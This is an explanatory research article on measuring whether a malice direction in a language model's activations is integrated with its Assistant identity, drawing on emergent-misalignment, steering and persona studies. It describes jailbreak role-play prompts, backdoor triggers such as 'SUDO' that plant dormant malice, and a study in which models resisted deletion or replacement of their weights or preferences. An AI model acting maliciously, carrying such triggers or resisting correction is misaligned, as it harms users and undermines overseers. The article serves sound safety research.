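# Measuring coupling between a trait direction and an identity direction in a language model's activations

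## Traits, identities and directions in activation space

A large language model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models, have found directions in the space of activations that track character traits, such as malice or flattery, and other directions that track which character the model is speaking as. Coupling is any dependence between a trait direction and an identity direction. Integration is a stronger condition, in which the trait belongs to the character that the model treats as itself, and that character produces and sustains the trait. The difference matters most for misaligned traits, which set a model against the people it is supposed to serve, because malice in the model's own character may need a different remedy from malice that only occurs alongside it.

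### Directions in the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The text is split into tokens, each a word or part of one, and for each token the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes its input from the vector and adds its output to it. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A layer's activation space is the set of all values the vector could take at that layer.

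A single number in the residual stream doesn't necessarily mean anything on its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the whole space, and the layers' weights with it, the model would behave exactly as before. So researchers look for directions. A direction is an arrow in activation space that combines the numbers in fixed proportions. To measure how strongly a direction r of length one is active in an activation x, researchers take the projection x·r by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products.

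The usual way to find a trait direction is to take a difference of means. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) do this for a trait they call Evil in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. For example, an evil answer to a question about a neighbour's lost wallet advises keeping the cash and returning the wallet empty. They have the model write answers under prompts that call for evil and under prompts that call for its opposite, and a second model discards answers that fail to show the intended trait or make no sense. They average the residual stream over the tokens of each remaining answer, then average over the answers in each group and subtract one group's mean from the other's.

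In a simplified example where the residual stream has only three numbers, two malicious answers have the activations (3, 2, 5) and (5, 0, 5), and two harmless ones have (0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0). The means are (4, 1, 5) and (1, 1, 1), and their difference is (3, 0, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction r = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The middle number is 0 because its average is the same in both groups. A new answer with the activation (2, 3, 1) has the projection 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. This is closer to the harmless mean's projection of 1.4 than to the malicious mean's 6.4.

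The subtraction keeps every average difference between the groups, including unintended ones. If the malicious answers are also more casual, the "malice" direction will partly represent casualness. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, accept that their own misalignment direction has this problem. They use the direction only to trace which parts of the model contribute to it, and do not treat a high score along it as a measure of misalignment.

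### Steering and ablation

A projection shows that a direction is active, which is a long way from showing that it does anything. To find that out, researchers change the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

x′ = x + αr

Here α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. Ablation removes the component along the direction and leaves the rest alone:

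x′ = x − (x·r)r

The notation follows *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), which applies both operations to refusals. In the three-number example, steering with α = 5 moves (2, 3, 1) to (5, 3, 5) and raises its projection from 2.0 to 7.0, beyond the malicious mean. Ablation moves the original point to (0.8, 3, −0.6), which has a projection of zero, below the harmless mean of 1.4. Ablation therefore removes even the amount of the direction that harmless answers normally have, so it does not return the model to an ordinary harmless state.

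A malice direction is sufficient for malicious behaviour if steering along it makes a well-behaved model malicious, and necessary if ablating it makes a malicious model behave well. Both inferences depend on the strength of the intervention. A steering coefficient α is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the activations, which varies between models and over the course of training, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues express steering strength as a fraction of the average length. Steering too strongly makes the text incoherent, so experimenters score coherence along with the trait.

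### Personas and the Assistant

People describe a language model as having a "character" because of how developers train it. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. The same is true of speeches and forum arguments, and on this account pretraining produces a model that can simulate a great many characters, or personas. Post-training, in which developers train the model on dialogues and reinforce helpful answers, then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, which becomes the default.

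Researchers use the word "persona" loosely, which causes trouble here. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the set of latent characteristics, such as values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use it for a single disposition, such as Evil, and acknowledge that nobody has yet defined it precisely. Their "persona vector" for evil is a trait direction, since it tracks a quality that many different characters can have. An identity direction tracks which character is speaking, or that the model is speaking about itself. The best known is the Assistant Axis (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, *The Assistant Axis*, 2026), which runs from the average of many role-played characters to the default Assistant. Steering models away from the Assistant end made them more readily identify as someone else.

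A trait does not necessarily stay with one character. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted working trait directions, including one for evil, from OLMo-3-7B after only 0.22% of its pretraining, long before the model had an Assistant character. Directions from very early checkpoints still steered the post-trained model. Traits can also move from one character to another during later training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that after models were fine-tuned on third-person stories about human characters, the Assistant showed some of those characters' traits, although the stories gave no direct evidence about the Assistant.

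### Emergent misalignment as the test case

Testing a measure of coupling requires a model with a known misaligned trait and a matching model without it. Emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, provides both. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers containing security holes, the model began to give malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared.

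Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the finding to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Models trained on incorrect advice became broadly misaligned by this standard, but models trained on correct advice in the same fields did not.

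Researchers call a model deliberately given such a flaw a model organism, after the species biologists keep for experiments. Haseeb and Tahir made three from the small open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by training it on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. On 168 prompts outside the training subjects, with eight answers to each, the three gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence. They trained a fourth model on benign medical advice as the control.

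Such controls are needed because harmless fine-tuning changes a model too. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained one copy of a model on bad advice and insecure code from four domains and another on the same quantity of benign data. Judges found 26.9% of the first model's answers misaligned and 1.0% of the second's. Yet the log-probability the models assigned to a fixed set of misaligned answers rose almost as much after benign training (by 115 units) as after harmful training (by 128). Without the benign copy for comparison, most of that rise would have looked like misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, use the same kind of control, pairing bad medical advice with matched good advice and insecure code with secure solutions to the same requests.

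Even a model organism gives acceptable answers, or at least not clearly misaligned ones, about two-thirds of the time. That rate could come from a single character who is sometimes malicious or from two characters taking turns.

### A malice direction that overlaps the Assistant direction

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice might have a strong malice direction that is active on questions unrelated to medicine and overlaps its Assistant direction. Would this overlap mean that malice has become a trait of the Assistant?

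Nadaf found a similar case in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf extracted a small set of directions that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Projecting these out of the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. But the extracted directions also overlapped the model's Assistant direction, with an average cosine of 0.565, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Nadaf then removed the overlapping part and repeated the experiment with the same outcome, so preventing the misalignment did not depend on the overlap. This result does not establish whose recklessness the directions represent.

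One possibility is that fine-tuning has changed the Assistant itself. Marks and colleagues interpret emergent misalignment this way. In their view, bad advice is evidence about what sort of person the Assistant is, and training on it shifts the model's picture of the Assistant towards malice or something like it.

Alternatively, the malice may belong to another character that now sometimes takes the Assistant's turn. Wang and colleagues found some support for this in the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini. The original model often referred to its role as ChatGPT, whereas versions they had rewarded for incorrect answers sometimes mentioned a different persona, such as a "bad boy". A later OpenAI post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), adds evidence from sparse autoencoder features, the many learned directions into which an auxiliary network decomposes activations.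 Fine-tuning on bad advice weakened a feature that is most active at the start of the Assistant's turn, and steering that feature back up brought misalignment below 1%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues likewise found that features for deception and manipulation grew in four open-weight models while assistant-identity features shrank. These results suggest that one character is displacing another, but OpenAI's feature also tracks a tone of clear and practical advice, so its decline could equally mean that the Assistant is still there and has changed its manner.

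The most mundane explanation for coupling is that both scores vary with the prompt. Requests for personal advice might raise both the malice score and the Assistant score, and requests for a poem might lower both, without either trait affecting the other. If the prompts that a researcher used to extract the two directions differ in a similar way, that shared difference will make the directions overlap.

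These possibilities call for opposite treatment. Developers can already strengthen the Assistant identity. Lu and colleagues do it with activation capping, which keeps activations within their normal range along the Assistant Axis. Anthropic, some of whose researchers took part in the work, reports that this cut harmful responses by roughly half. Training that strengthens the Assistant should suppress the malice if it belongs to a rival character, but could strengthen it if it has become part of the Assistant. In the second case, a monitor for drift away from the Assistant would also detect none.

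Drake and Eberstadt give a reason to take the second prospect seriously. Ablating a misalignment direction in one of their misaligned models cut its rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. Steering a model away from the direction while it trained on bad medical advice might look like a sensible remedy, but it raised the rate from about 24% to about 50%. Steering along random directions did not raise the rate. They intervened on the trait and not on the identity, so the results do not bear on which identity the malice belongs to.

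Four kinds of measure can help distinguish the possibilities. Cosine similarity gives the angle between the trait direction and the identity direction. Principal angles extend the comparison to subspaces, for cases where the trait or the identity takes up several dimensions. Co-activation measures record whether the two are active on the same text, which can happen even when they are orthogonal. Interventions are the only direct test of whether one causally influences the other, because they steer or ablate one and measure the effect on the other.

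## Stating what coupling and integration would each predict

In this example, the trait is malice and the identity is the Assistant, and a higher identity score means the model is more Assistant-like. A positive cosine or correlation then means that malice goes with the Assistant, and a negative one means that it goes with the Assistant's absence. A large cosine or a strong correlation can arise in several ways, only some of which would make malice part of the Assistant's character, so it helps to write down the possible causal structures and their predictions before measuring anything.

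### Six causal structures

The trait and identity scores might correlate only because the prompt affects both. This is likely because prompts strongly influence the identity score. Lu and colleagues took 15,000 user messages from simulated conversations and used the meaning of each message to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the Assistant Axis. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, depending on the model, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Technical questions kept models near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures moved them away. If shared prompts explain a correlation between malice and the identity score, it should disappear when researchers compare many answers to the same prompt.

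The two directions may instead have a shared component, such as a formal tone. Suppose that m, n and s are perpendicular directions of length one for pure malice, pure Assistant identity and formality, and that the extracted malice direction r and Assistant direction q are:

r = 0.8m + 0.6s

q = 0.8n + 0.6s

The cosine between the two directions is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which comes entirely from formality. Steering along q with a strength of 10 raises the malice score by 3.6 but leaves the amount of m unchanged, so the answers become more formal but no more malicious. Researchers therefore have to look for the effect on malice in the model's answers as well as in its activations.

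A third possibility is that the malice belongs to a rival character, who appears when the model moves away from the Assistant. Some of Lu and colleagues' steering results fit this. They gave three models jailbreak prompts that told the model to play someone likely to comply with a harmful request, such as a violent eco-extremist. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given only the harmful question. Steering towards the Assistant made harmful answers much less common, and steering away made them slightly more common. But distance from the Assistant does not determine which character replaces it. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant on the axis, and the demon gives more harmful answers.

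The identity may also produce the trait. Marks and colleagues describe a harmless example from Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when prompted to respond as Pangolin, although the training included no demonstrations of this. When the identity produces the trait, the two directions need not overlap, since later layers can compute the trait from the identity. But they probably will overlap if researchers extract the identity direction by a difference of means from a model whose Assistant is already malicious, because the subtraction keeps whatever the Assistant does more than other characters.

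The trait can also shift the identity. Some jailbreaks add near-gibberish to a request, which makes the model open its reply with a phrase like "Sure, here's". Marks and colleagues suggest that the model infers from this opening that the Assistant is complying, and continues accordingly. A malicious first sentence could similarly change which character the model portrays in the rest of the reply.

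Finally, both directions may measure a single variable. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, which treats character as a hidden variable that controls behaviour across many tasks. They fine-tuned two models on answers written in an openly evil voice, then gave them harmful requests framed to suit an evil character. The fine-tuned models supplied usable harmful instructions 76% and 81% of the time, compared with 1% and 0% before training. Successful requests strongly activated the evil direction, while blunt requests that failed left it near its baseline. Su and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and they do not claim that character is the only variable. They tracked a trait direction but no identity direction, so their results do not show whether the two measure a single variable.

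| Structure | Cosine | Co-activation | Effect on malice of weakening the Assistant | Effect on malice of strengthening the Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prompt | No fixed sign; near zero if the extraction prompts match | Either sign; disappears when the prompt is constant | None | None |
| Shared component | Either sign; near zero without the component | Same sign as the cosine; disappears without the component | Score changes, malicious behaviour does not | Score changes, malicious behaviour does not |
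| Rival character | Negative | Negative | Rises, if the malicious character takes over | Falls |
| Identity produces trait | Zero or positive | Positive | Falls | Rises |
| Trait shifts identity | No fixed sign | Positive or negative, depending on which way malice moves the identity | None | None |
| Single variable | Near 1 or near −1 | Strong, with the same sign as the cosine | Falls if the cosine is positive, rises if it is negative | Rises if the cosine is positive, falls if it is negative |

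Steering along the identity direction leaves malice unchanged both when a shared prompt affects the two scores and when malice shifts the identity, so it cannot distinguish these cases. Steering along the malice direction can, because the identity score moves only if malice shifts the identity. It also helps distinguish an identity that produces malice from a single variable represented by two directions with a positive cosine.

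The same model can have different structures at different times. If emergent misalignment works as Marks and colleagues suggest, the trait shifts the identity during training, and the identity produces the trait afterwards. The table describes a model after training.

### A corrupted Assistant or a different character

The rival-character structure can produce very strong coupling, even though it is the opposite of integration. A researcher who reports only the absolute value of the cosine would give the same number for an Assistant that has become malicious and for a separate malicious character that appears when the Assistant is absent.

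The sign is informative only if the identity direction points towards the Assistant as it is after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning has corrupted the Assistant, an axis extracted from the original model still points towards the old Assistant. Steering along it might restore the old character and reduce malice, just as it would if a different character had replaced the Assistant, so OpenAI's success in suppressing misalignment with an assistant feature fits both explanations. Researchers should therefore also extract an axis from the misaligned model. But an axis that runs towards a malicious Assistant will include some malice, and steering along it will make the model more malicious almost by construction. Researchers have to subtract the malice component before the result is very informative.

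We also can't tell the two cases apart by where a feature originally came from. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and is also active on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Marks and colleagues point out that models use the same internal representations for the Assistant as for other characters, so a misaligned model with this feature active could be speaking as one of those characters or as a villainous Assistant.

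### Why losing the trait is not enough

If ablating the Assistant direction makes a malicious model harmless, that does not by itself show that the Assistant produced the malice, because ablation may have removed everything the character does, including its ability to answer at all. When Lu and colleagues steered two of their models to the extreme non-Assistant end of the axis, the models began to write mystical, poetic prose. A judge looking for harmful advice would find little in such text, whether or not the Assistant had produced the malice.

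Control traits help show whether malice depends on the identity more than other traits do. Suppose ablating the identity direction cuts malicious answers from 30% to 10%, a relative fall of about 67%. If two unrelated habits, such as sarcasm and a fondness for lists, each fall from 40% to 14%, or by 65%, malice depends on the identity hardly more than they do. If they each fall only from 40% to 36%, or by 10%, the relative fall in malice is 57 percentage points larger, and that difference would be worth explaining.

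Grammar and arithmetic are useful controls because almost any character would have these abilities, so a large fall in them indicates general damage. Helpfulness is a useful control because it is an established trait of the Assistant and should fall when the Assistant identity is ablated. If it remains, the ablation has probably missed the identity. If malice is integrated into that identity, it should fall along with helpfulness while arithmetic stays largely intact.

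Even a large excess leaves some doubt about direction and scope. Ablation lowers the identity to an unusual level, where a trait could vanish even if the two don't vary together within the identity's normal range. The trait could also depend on the Assistant for one kind of question and on nothing specific for the rest.

### Conditions for integration

It is therefore safer to treat integration as a set of conditions, each of which could fail while the others hold:

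- Dependence: weakening the identity reduces the trait by more than it reduces control traits.
- Growth: strengthening the identity increases the trait, while the model's answers remain coherent.
- Recurrence: the trait appears across the subjects and kinds of conversation in which that character speaks.
- Self-attribution: the model ascribes the trait to the character it describes as itself, as tests of its self-reports can show.

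A rival character's malice fails dependence and growth because it changes in the opposite direction from the one they predict. Malice that merely shares a prompt or a tone with the Assistant also fails both, because it doesn't change, at least in the model's answers. A single variable with a positive cosine satisfies both. It is then a little odd to say that the character produces the malice, since there is only one variable, but the practical consequence is the same because nobody could strengthen the Assistant without strengthening the malice.

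Recurrence is harder to interpret for traits that can lie dormant. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 prompts that began with a trigger, such as "persona: evil" or "SUDO", followed by malicious answers, and on 500 prompts without a trigger, followed by harmless answers. The models then showed the trait when the trigger was present and stayed near baseline when it was absent. A person who is cruel only when provoked still has a cruel disposition, so a narrow trigger does not by itself mean that the malice belongs to another character. If the identity score stays at the Assistant's usual level while malice rises, the Assistant has a conditional trait, but if the score falls, the trigger has probably brought in another character.

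### Comparison with human identity

Philosophers have similarly asked what makes a desire a person's own. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that this is determined by the person's second-order volitions, which are desires about which of their desires should lead to action. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wishes the craving did not move him to act, so he can say that he takes the drug because of "a force other than his own". A willing addict has the same craving and is delighted by it. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view on which of his desires should lead to action.

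The unwilling addict shows that self-attribution, as stated, is too weak. He would truthfully report his craving, and a model that describes itself as malicious may likewise be reporting a trait it would rather not have. Frankfurt would care more about whether the model wants to act on the malice. Researchers might investigate this by asking whether it would approve of the trait's removal. A model with no consistent view would resemble the wanton, and Frankfurt's criterion would not determine whose malice it was.

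Frankfurt's willing addict is a problem for the dependence and growth conditions. His craving would persist whatever he thought of it, yet Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will. An Assistant could likewise endorse malice that it does not produce. Frankfurt would count this malice as the Assistant's own, even though it would not meet the conditions listed above. They disagree partly because Frankfurt is interested in free will and moral responsibility, whereas a developer needs to know what will happen if training strengthens the Assistant. Endorsement alone doesn't predict that. It seems best to keep the causal conditions and record endorsement separately, since a model might defend a trait it endorses.

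Appealing to second-order volitions also leads to a regress, because if they determine which desires are a person's own, we can ask what determines which second-order volitions are the person's own. Frankfurt's reply, as given in a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), is that when people identify decisively with a desire, their commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. A language model's stated views can change with the wording of a question, so a decisive commitment would at least have to persist when the question is reworded. Self-attribution should therefore recur across contexts, just as the trait itself should.

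In *Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept*, Chen and Urminsky (2016) asked 239 people about 16 features of a person, including honesty, shyness and childhood memories. Participants marked which features caused which, and rated how much a change in each would disrupt the person's identity. Features with more causal links received higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.60 when people judged themselves. Some of this correlation came from including unimportant features such as height. Within individual participants, the correlation averaged 0.34 across all the features and 0.15 across the 12 important ones. Another experiment varied the causal links. In one story, a man's memories of a lonely childhood caused his shyness, and in another, his shyness caused the memories. The results also supported the idea that causally central features define a person more.

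None of the four conditions covers this kind of centrality, because they concern only the link between a trait and a character. Even a fondness for lists could satisfy all of them. Malice that also shaped the Assistant's honesty, humour and aims would be a much larger part of who the Assistant is. Researchers could estimate centrality by steering along the malice direction and recording which other traits change. This would also help them choose controls, because a control trait that depends on malice will fall with it and make the excess look too small. However, Chen and Urminsky measured people's beliefs about identity, which may be a poor guide to how a language model is organised.

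### What "self" refers to

Integration also presupposes a character that the model treats as itself, and it is not obvious what "itself" refers to. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) consider five candidates: the model's weights, the running instance, the family of related models, the goal it pursues and its stable preferences. For each candidate, they fine-tuned five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues that stated what "I" refers to and when it would end, but expressed no wishes or values. Hao and Ho then asked the models to approve or decline changes to their own deployment.

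Models that identified with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Models that identified with their preferences rejected the replacement of those preferences 24 points more often. In 14 of 20 comparisons, the models became more willing to accept changes to things they did not identify with, so they had not simply become more stubborn. The models were choosing in hypothetical scenarios, and Hao and Ho trained each variant only once. Still, the results suggest that a model's attitude to losing a malicious disposition could depend on what it takes itself to be. A model might defend its malice as part of itself if it identifies with its preferences, but accept losing it if it identifies with its running process.

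Hao and Ho connect the preference view with Frankfurt, but their version is broader than his. It counts every disposition the model has as part of the self, however the model acquired it, so it would include the unwilling addict's craving.

Their list also leaves out the Assistant character that Marks and colleagues describe. Chalmers proposes another candidate in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he argues that users talk to virtual entities, each bound to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to an abstract model or hardware. The choice of candidate affects how to interpret a trait that recurs. If malice appears in a hundred conversations, one Assistant has a persistent trait on the character view, whereas on Chalmers's view a hundred entities have similar dispositions, and the recurrence is evidence about how the model produces them.

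There is a good case that no single variable in the model corresponds to "the self". Hao and Ho argue that language models have no natural, unique self-boundary, and they moved the boundary by training on fairly little data. Shanahan, an AI researcher, describes models as playing a distribution of characters at once. In the activations, Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 dimensions to capture 70% of the variation among role-played characters. The default Assistant lies near the extreme of the main dimension but well inside the range on the others they examined, so a score near the Assistant's on the main dimension narrows down which character is speaking but does not identify it.

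The Assistant's preferences also appear in text that is not the Assistant's, so whatever carries them is also active outside the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. If it landed heads, the user would give the model a dice problem, and if it landed tails, the user would ask for a script for poisoning a city's water. Continuing the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the experiment, the pretrained model behind Sonnet 4.5 typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

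These are strong reasons not to call any one direction "the self" or expect a yes-or-no answer about whether a drive is the model's own. They count less against the narrower claim that malice rises and falls with a specified character, recurs when that character speaks, and appears in its self-descriptions. Researchers can test that claim without deciding what the self is, as long as they specify the character and the direction or subspace they used to represent it.

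Some drives may not belong to any character. Marks and colleagues describe a hypothetical model trained to maximise user engagement. It might learn to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention, even though none of the characters cares about engagement. The drive would be in the mechanism that selects characters, so removing any one character would not remove it. Such a drive, if harmful, would fail the conditions for integration with the Assistant but could be just as dangerous as an integrated one.

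## Extracting the trait direction and the identity direction

To test the conditions for integration, researchers need one vector for malice and another for the Assistant. They must make a choice at each step of extracting these vectors, and some choices make the two overlap even if malice has nothing to do with the Assistant.

### The trait direction

The usual method applies the difference of means to a model's answers under contrasting system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation). Lu and colleagues had another model write five pairs of system prompts for each of 240 traits. A pair for impoliteness might contrast an instruction to be harsh with an instruction to stay polite. Using several pairs reduces the influence of any one phrasing. The choice of model to write the prompts seems to matter little, at least for steering. *PERSONA* (2026) compared models from several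 families as prompt writers, and even small open models produced vectors that effectively controlled the personality of LLaMA-3-8B.

Measuring the angle between two directions takes more care than finding a vector that steers, because two vectors can both steer well and still point in quite different directions. The earliest trait directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted could already steer the finished model, but they had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the versions from the end of pretraining.

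The questions also affect which kind of malice the direction represents. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil answers used to build their vectors into four types: harm as a means to an end, retaliation for a wounded ego, harm in the service of an ideal, and sadism. Retaliation and harm in the service of an ideal were rare, partly because of the questions they had asked. A direction built from such answers might miss an Assistant that harms people because it believes it is doing good, which is one of the more worrying kinds of misalignment.

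A judge model then filters the answers. Lu and colleagues kept a trait only if at least ten pairs of contrasting answers differed by 50 points or more on a 100-point scale. The filter can introduce its own bias. A well-behaved model will often refuse to be evil, so the answers that pass the filter may mostly be ones where it has dropped the Assistant and adopted another character. The malice direction would then include a shift away from the Assistant.

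Drake and Eberstadt use no instructions. They ask an already misaligned model ordinary questions and subtract the mean activation of its aligned answers from that of its misaligned ones. Nobody has told the model to act a part, so if the misaligned answers involve a different character, that is a finding about the model. Misaligned answers can be scarce, however. Drake and Eberstadt had between 38 and 177 for each type of training data, and one of their training runs produced too few to estimate a direction.

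Researchers must then choose which tokens to average over. Most use all the tokens of the response, because the content and syntax of individual answers account for much of the variation in activations. In ordinary chat answers, Lu and colleagues found that differences between characters explained only 19% to 34% of the variance. However, a single malicious sentence in a long and otherwise harmless answer will hardly change the mean. The trait and identity directions should also come from the same kind of token. If one comes from whole responses and the other from the marker that opens the model's turn, differences between those positions will affect the angle between the directions.

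The last choice is the layer. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tried steering at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. Steering towards honesty worked best around layer 26 and towards compassion around layer 29, while steering at the earliest and latest layers worked poorly. Honest and dishonest answers were easiest to tell apart around layer 32. A sensible procedure is to choose the layer where the trait direction works best on questions not used to extract it, and then extract the identity direction at the same layer. Choosing the layer with the largest cosine between the two directions would exaggerate their overlap.

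### Four candidates for the identity direction

The Assistant Axis is the most thoroughly tested candidate. Lu and colleagues began with 275 roles, ranging from editor and jester to ghost and hive. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers. A judge sorted these by whether the model had taken on the role completely, had played it while still identifying as an AI, or had not played it. For each role with at least ten suitable answers, they averaged the activations over the response tokens to get a role vector. They also asked the same questions of the default Assistant, either with no system prompt or with a plain one such as "Respond as yourself". The axis is

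q = a − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K)/K

where a is the mean activation of the default Assistant and p₁ to p_K are the vectors for the roles that the model played completely.

Lu and colleagues computed the axis for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a check, they ran a principal component analysis on the role vectors. The first component is the direction along which the characters differ most. It is computed without the Assistant's activations, yet its cosine with the axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model and above 0.60 at all layers. The agreement may not hold in other models. In Llama 3.1 70B, the first component did not clearly separate Assistant-like characters from the rest, so Lu and colleagues recommend computing the axis by subtraction.

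The axis measures how much a character resembles the Assistant, not whether the model treats that character as itself. Consultants, reviewers and other sober professionals score highly. Lu and colleagues also ran the role-played answers through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has had no post-training. The first component was nearly the same (cosine 0.93), so much of what it tracks existed before the model was trained to play the Assistant.

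A simpler candidate for the identity direction is the difference between the mean activations of a post-trained (instruct) model and its base model. Drake and Eberstadt used this as a measure of alignment training in Qwen2.5-32B. When they fine-tuned the instruct model on either secure or insecure code, its activations moved back towards the base model, with cosines of about −0.75 to −0.80. The direction therefore seems to reflect the general effects of post-training, including changes in format and tone, and to be a poor measure of who is speaking. It was nearly perpendicular to their misalignment direction, with an average absolute cosine of 0.04, but for the same reason this is only weak evidence that malice is separate from the Assistant.

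The instruct-minus-base difference also depends on the chat template, the set of markers that divides text into user and assistant turns. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, averaged the activations of eight pairs of base and instruct models on questions about themselves. The instruct model without a template was on average 38% of the way from the base model without a template to the instruct model with one, and adding the template covered the remaining 62%. A researcher who used the template for only one of the two models would have measured mostly the effect of the template. Drake and Eberstadt avoided this problem by giving both models the same plain format.

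The third candidate is a direction for self-reference. In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) asked Llama 3.1-8B to examine its own processing and report any "glints", and separately to describe light glinting off a lake. Dadfar recorded the last layer's activation wherever the model wrote "glint". The average cosine similarity between these activations was 0.96 or 0.97 within each context and 0.53 between contexts. The direction is the difference between the two contexts' mean activations. It also distinguished 20 new introspective prompts from 20 prompts on other subjects, such as the freezing of water, with the group means 4.27 standard deviations apart.

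Using the same word in both contexts is a clever control, but "glint" means a moment of recognition in one and a reflection of light in the other. The new prompts rule out a direction that represents only these two senses, but it could still represent inner life in general, because the introspective prompts and the prompts about water differ in subject. It would help to know how text about a fictional diarist examining her own thoughts scores. If it scores as highly as text about the model examining itself, the direction represents introspection by any character.

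Maczan's directions describe how a model talks about itself. One separates answers with disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" from answers without them, and another does the same for claims of experience such as "I feel". In three models, the cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.17 to 0.44, so there is no single direction for self-description. Without the chat template, the rate of disclaimers in eight instruct models fell from 53% to 36%, and claims of experience rose from 1% to 15%, so researchers should keep the template the same on both sides of any identity contrast.

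Sparse autoencoder features are the fourth candidate. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma-3-4B-IT answering as the Assistant, playing four roles that included a janitor and a dog, and writing stories. They recorded which features were active at the tokens between turns and at the pronouns "you" and "I". They then discarded features that were rarely active, about equally active in every setting, or dependent on the exact wording of the prompt, which left 108 of 11,755 features at layer 9. Steering showed that four of these make the model answer as the Assistant. For example, when one was turned up, the model might describe how it would play the janitor instead of speaking as him. Three of the four worked even after the model had begun to play its role.

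The researchers selected these features by steering, so there is good evidence that they can bring the Assistant back. They are less useful as a score because their activity does not show who is speaking. As a group, the layer-9 features that induced Assistant-like behaviour were about as active in stories as in the Assistant's own answers. Danilov and colleagues also found no summoning features at the two later layers they examined, so researchers who wanted to measure the angle between a summoning feature and the malice direction would have to extract the malice direction again at layer 9, where it may be less reliable.

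The candidate identity directions can also give different results for the same conversation. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, users who pressed a model to reflect on its own processing moved it away from the Assistant end of the axis. Such requests closely resemble the ones that raise Dadfar's self-reference score. A malice direction could therefore have a positive cosine with one identity direction and a negative cosine with the other. The Assistant Axis is probably the best default for measuring whether malice is associated with the Assistant, because it compares the Assistant with a wide range of alternatives and researchers have tested its effects on behaviour. A self-reference direction is a useful second measurement, but it shows whether malice is associated with self-reference.

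### How the construction can build in an overlap

The Assistant Axis subtracts the average role from the Assistant, so it includes any trait that the roles have more or less of. The roles used by Lu and colleagues include a demon, a saboteur and a narcissist as well as an angel and a healer. Suppose that the Assistant differs from the average role by 5 units along a pure identity direction n, and that malice has its own perpendicular direction m. Villains score 10 on malice, and everyone else, including the Assistant, scores 0. If a fifth of the roles are villains, the average role scores 2 and the axis becomes

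q = 5n − 2m

The identity direction's cosine with the malice direction is −2/√29, or about −0.37. This negative value comes entirely from the villains in the set of roles, and without them the cosine would be zero. A researcher who did not check the roles could mistake this for evidence that malice belongs to a rival character.

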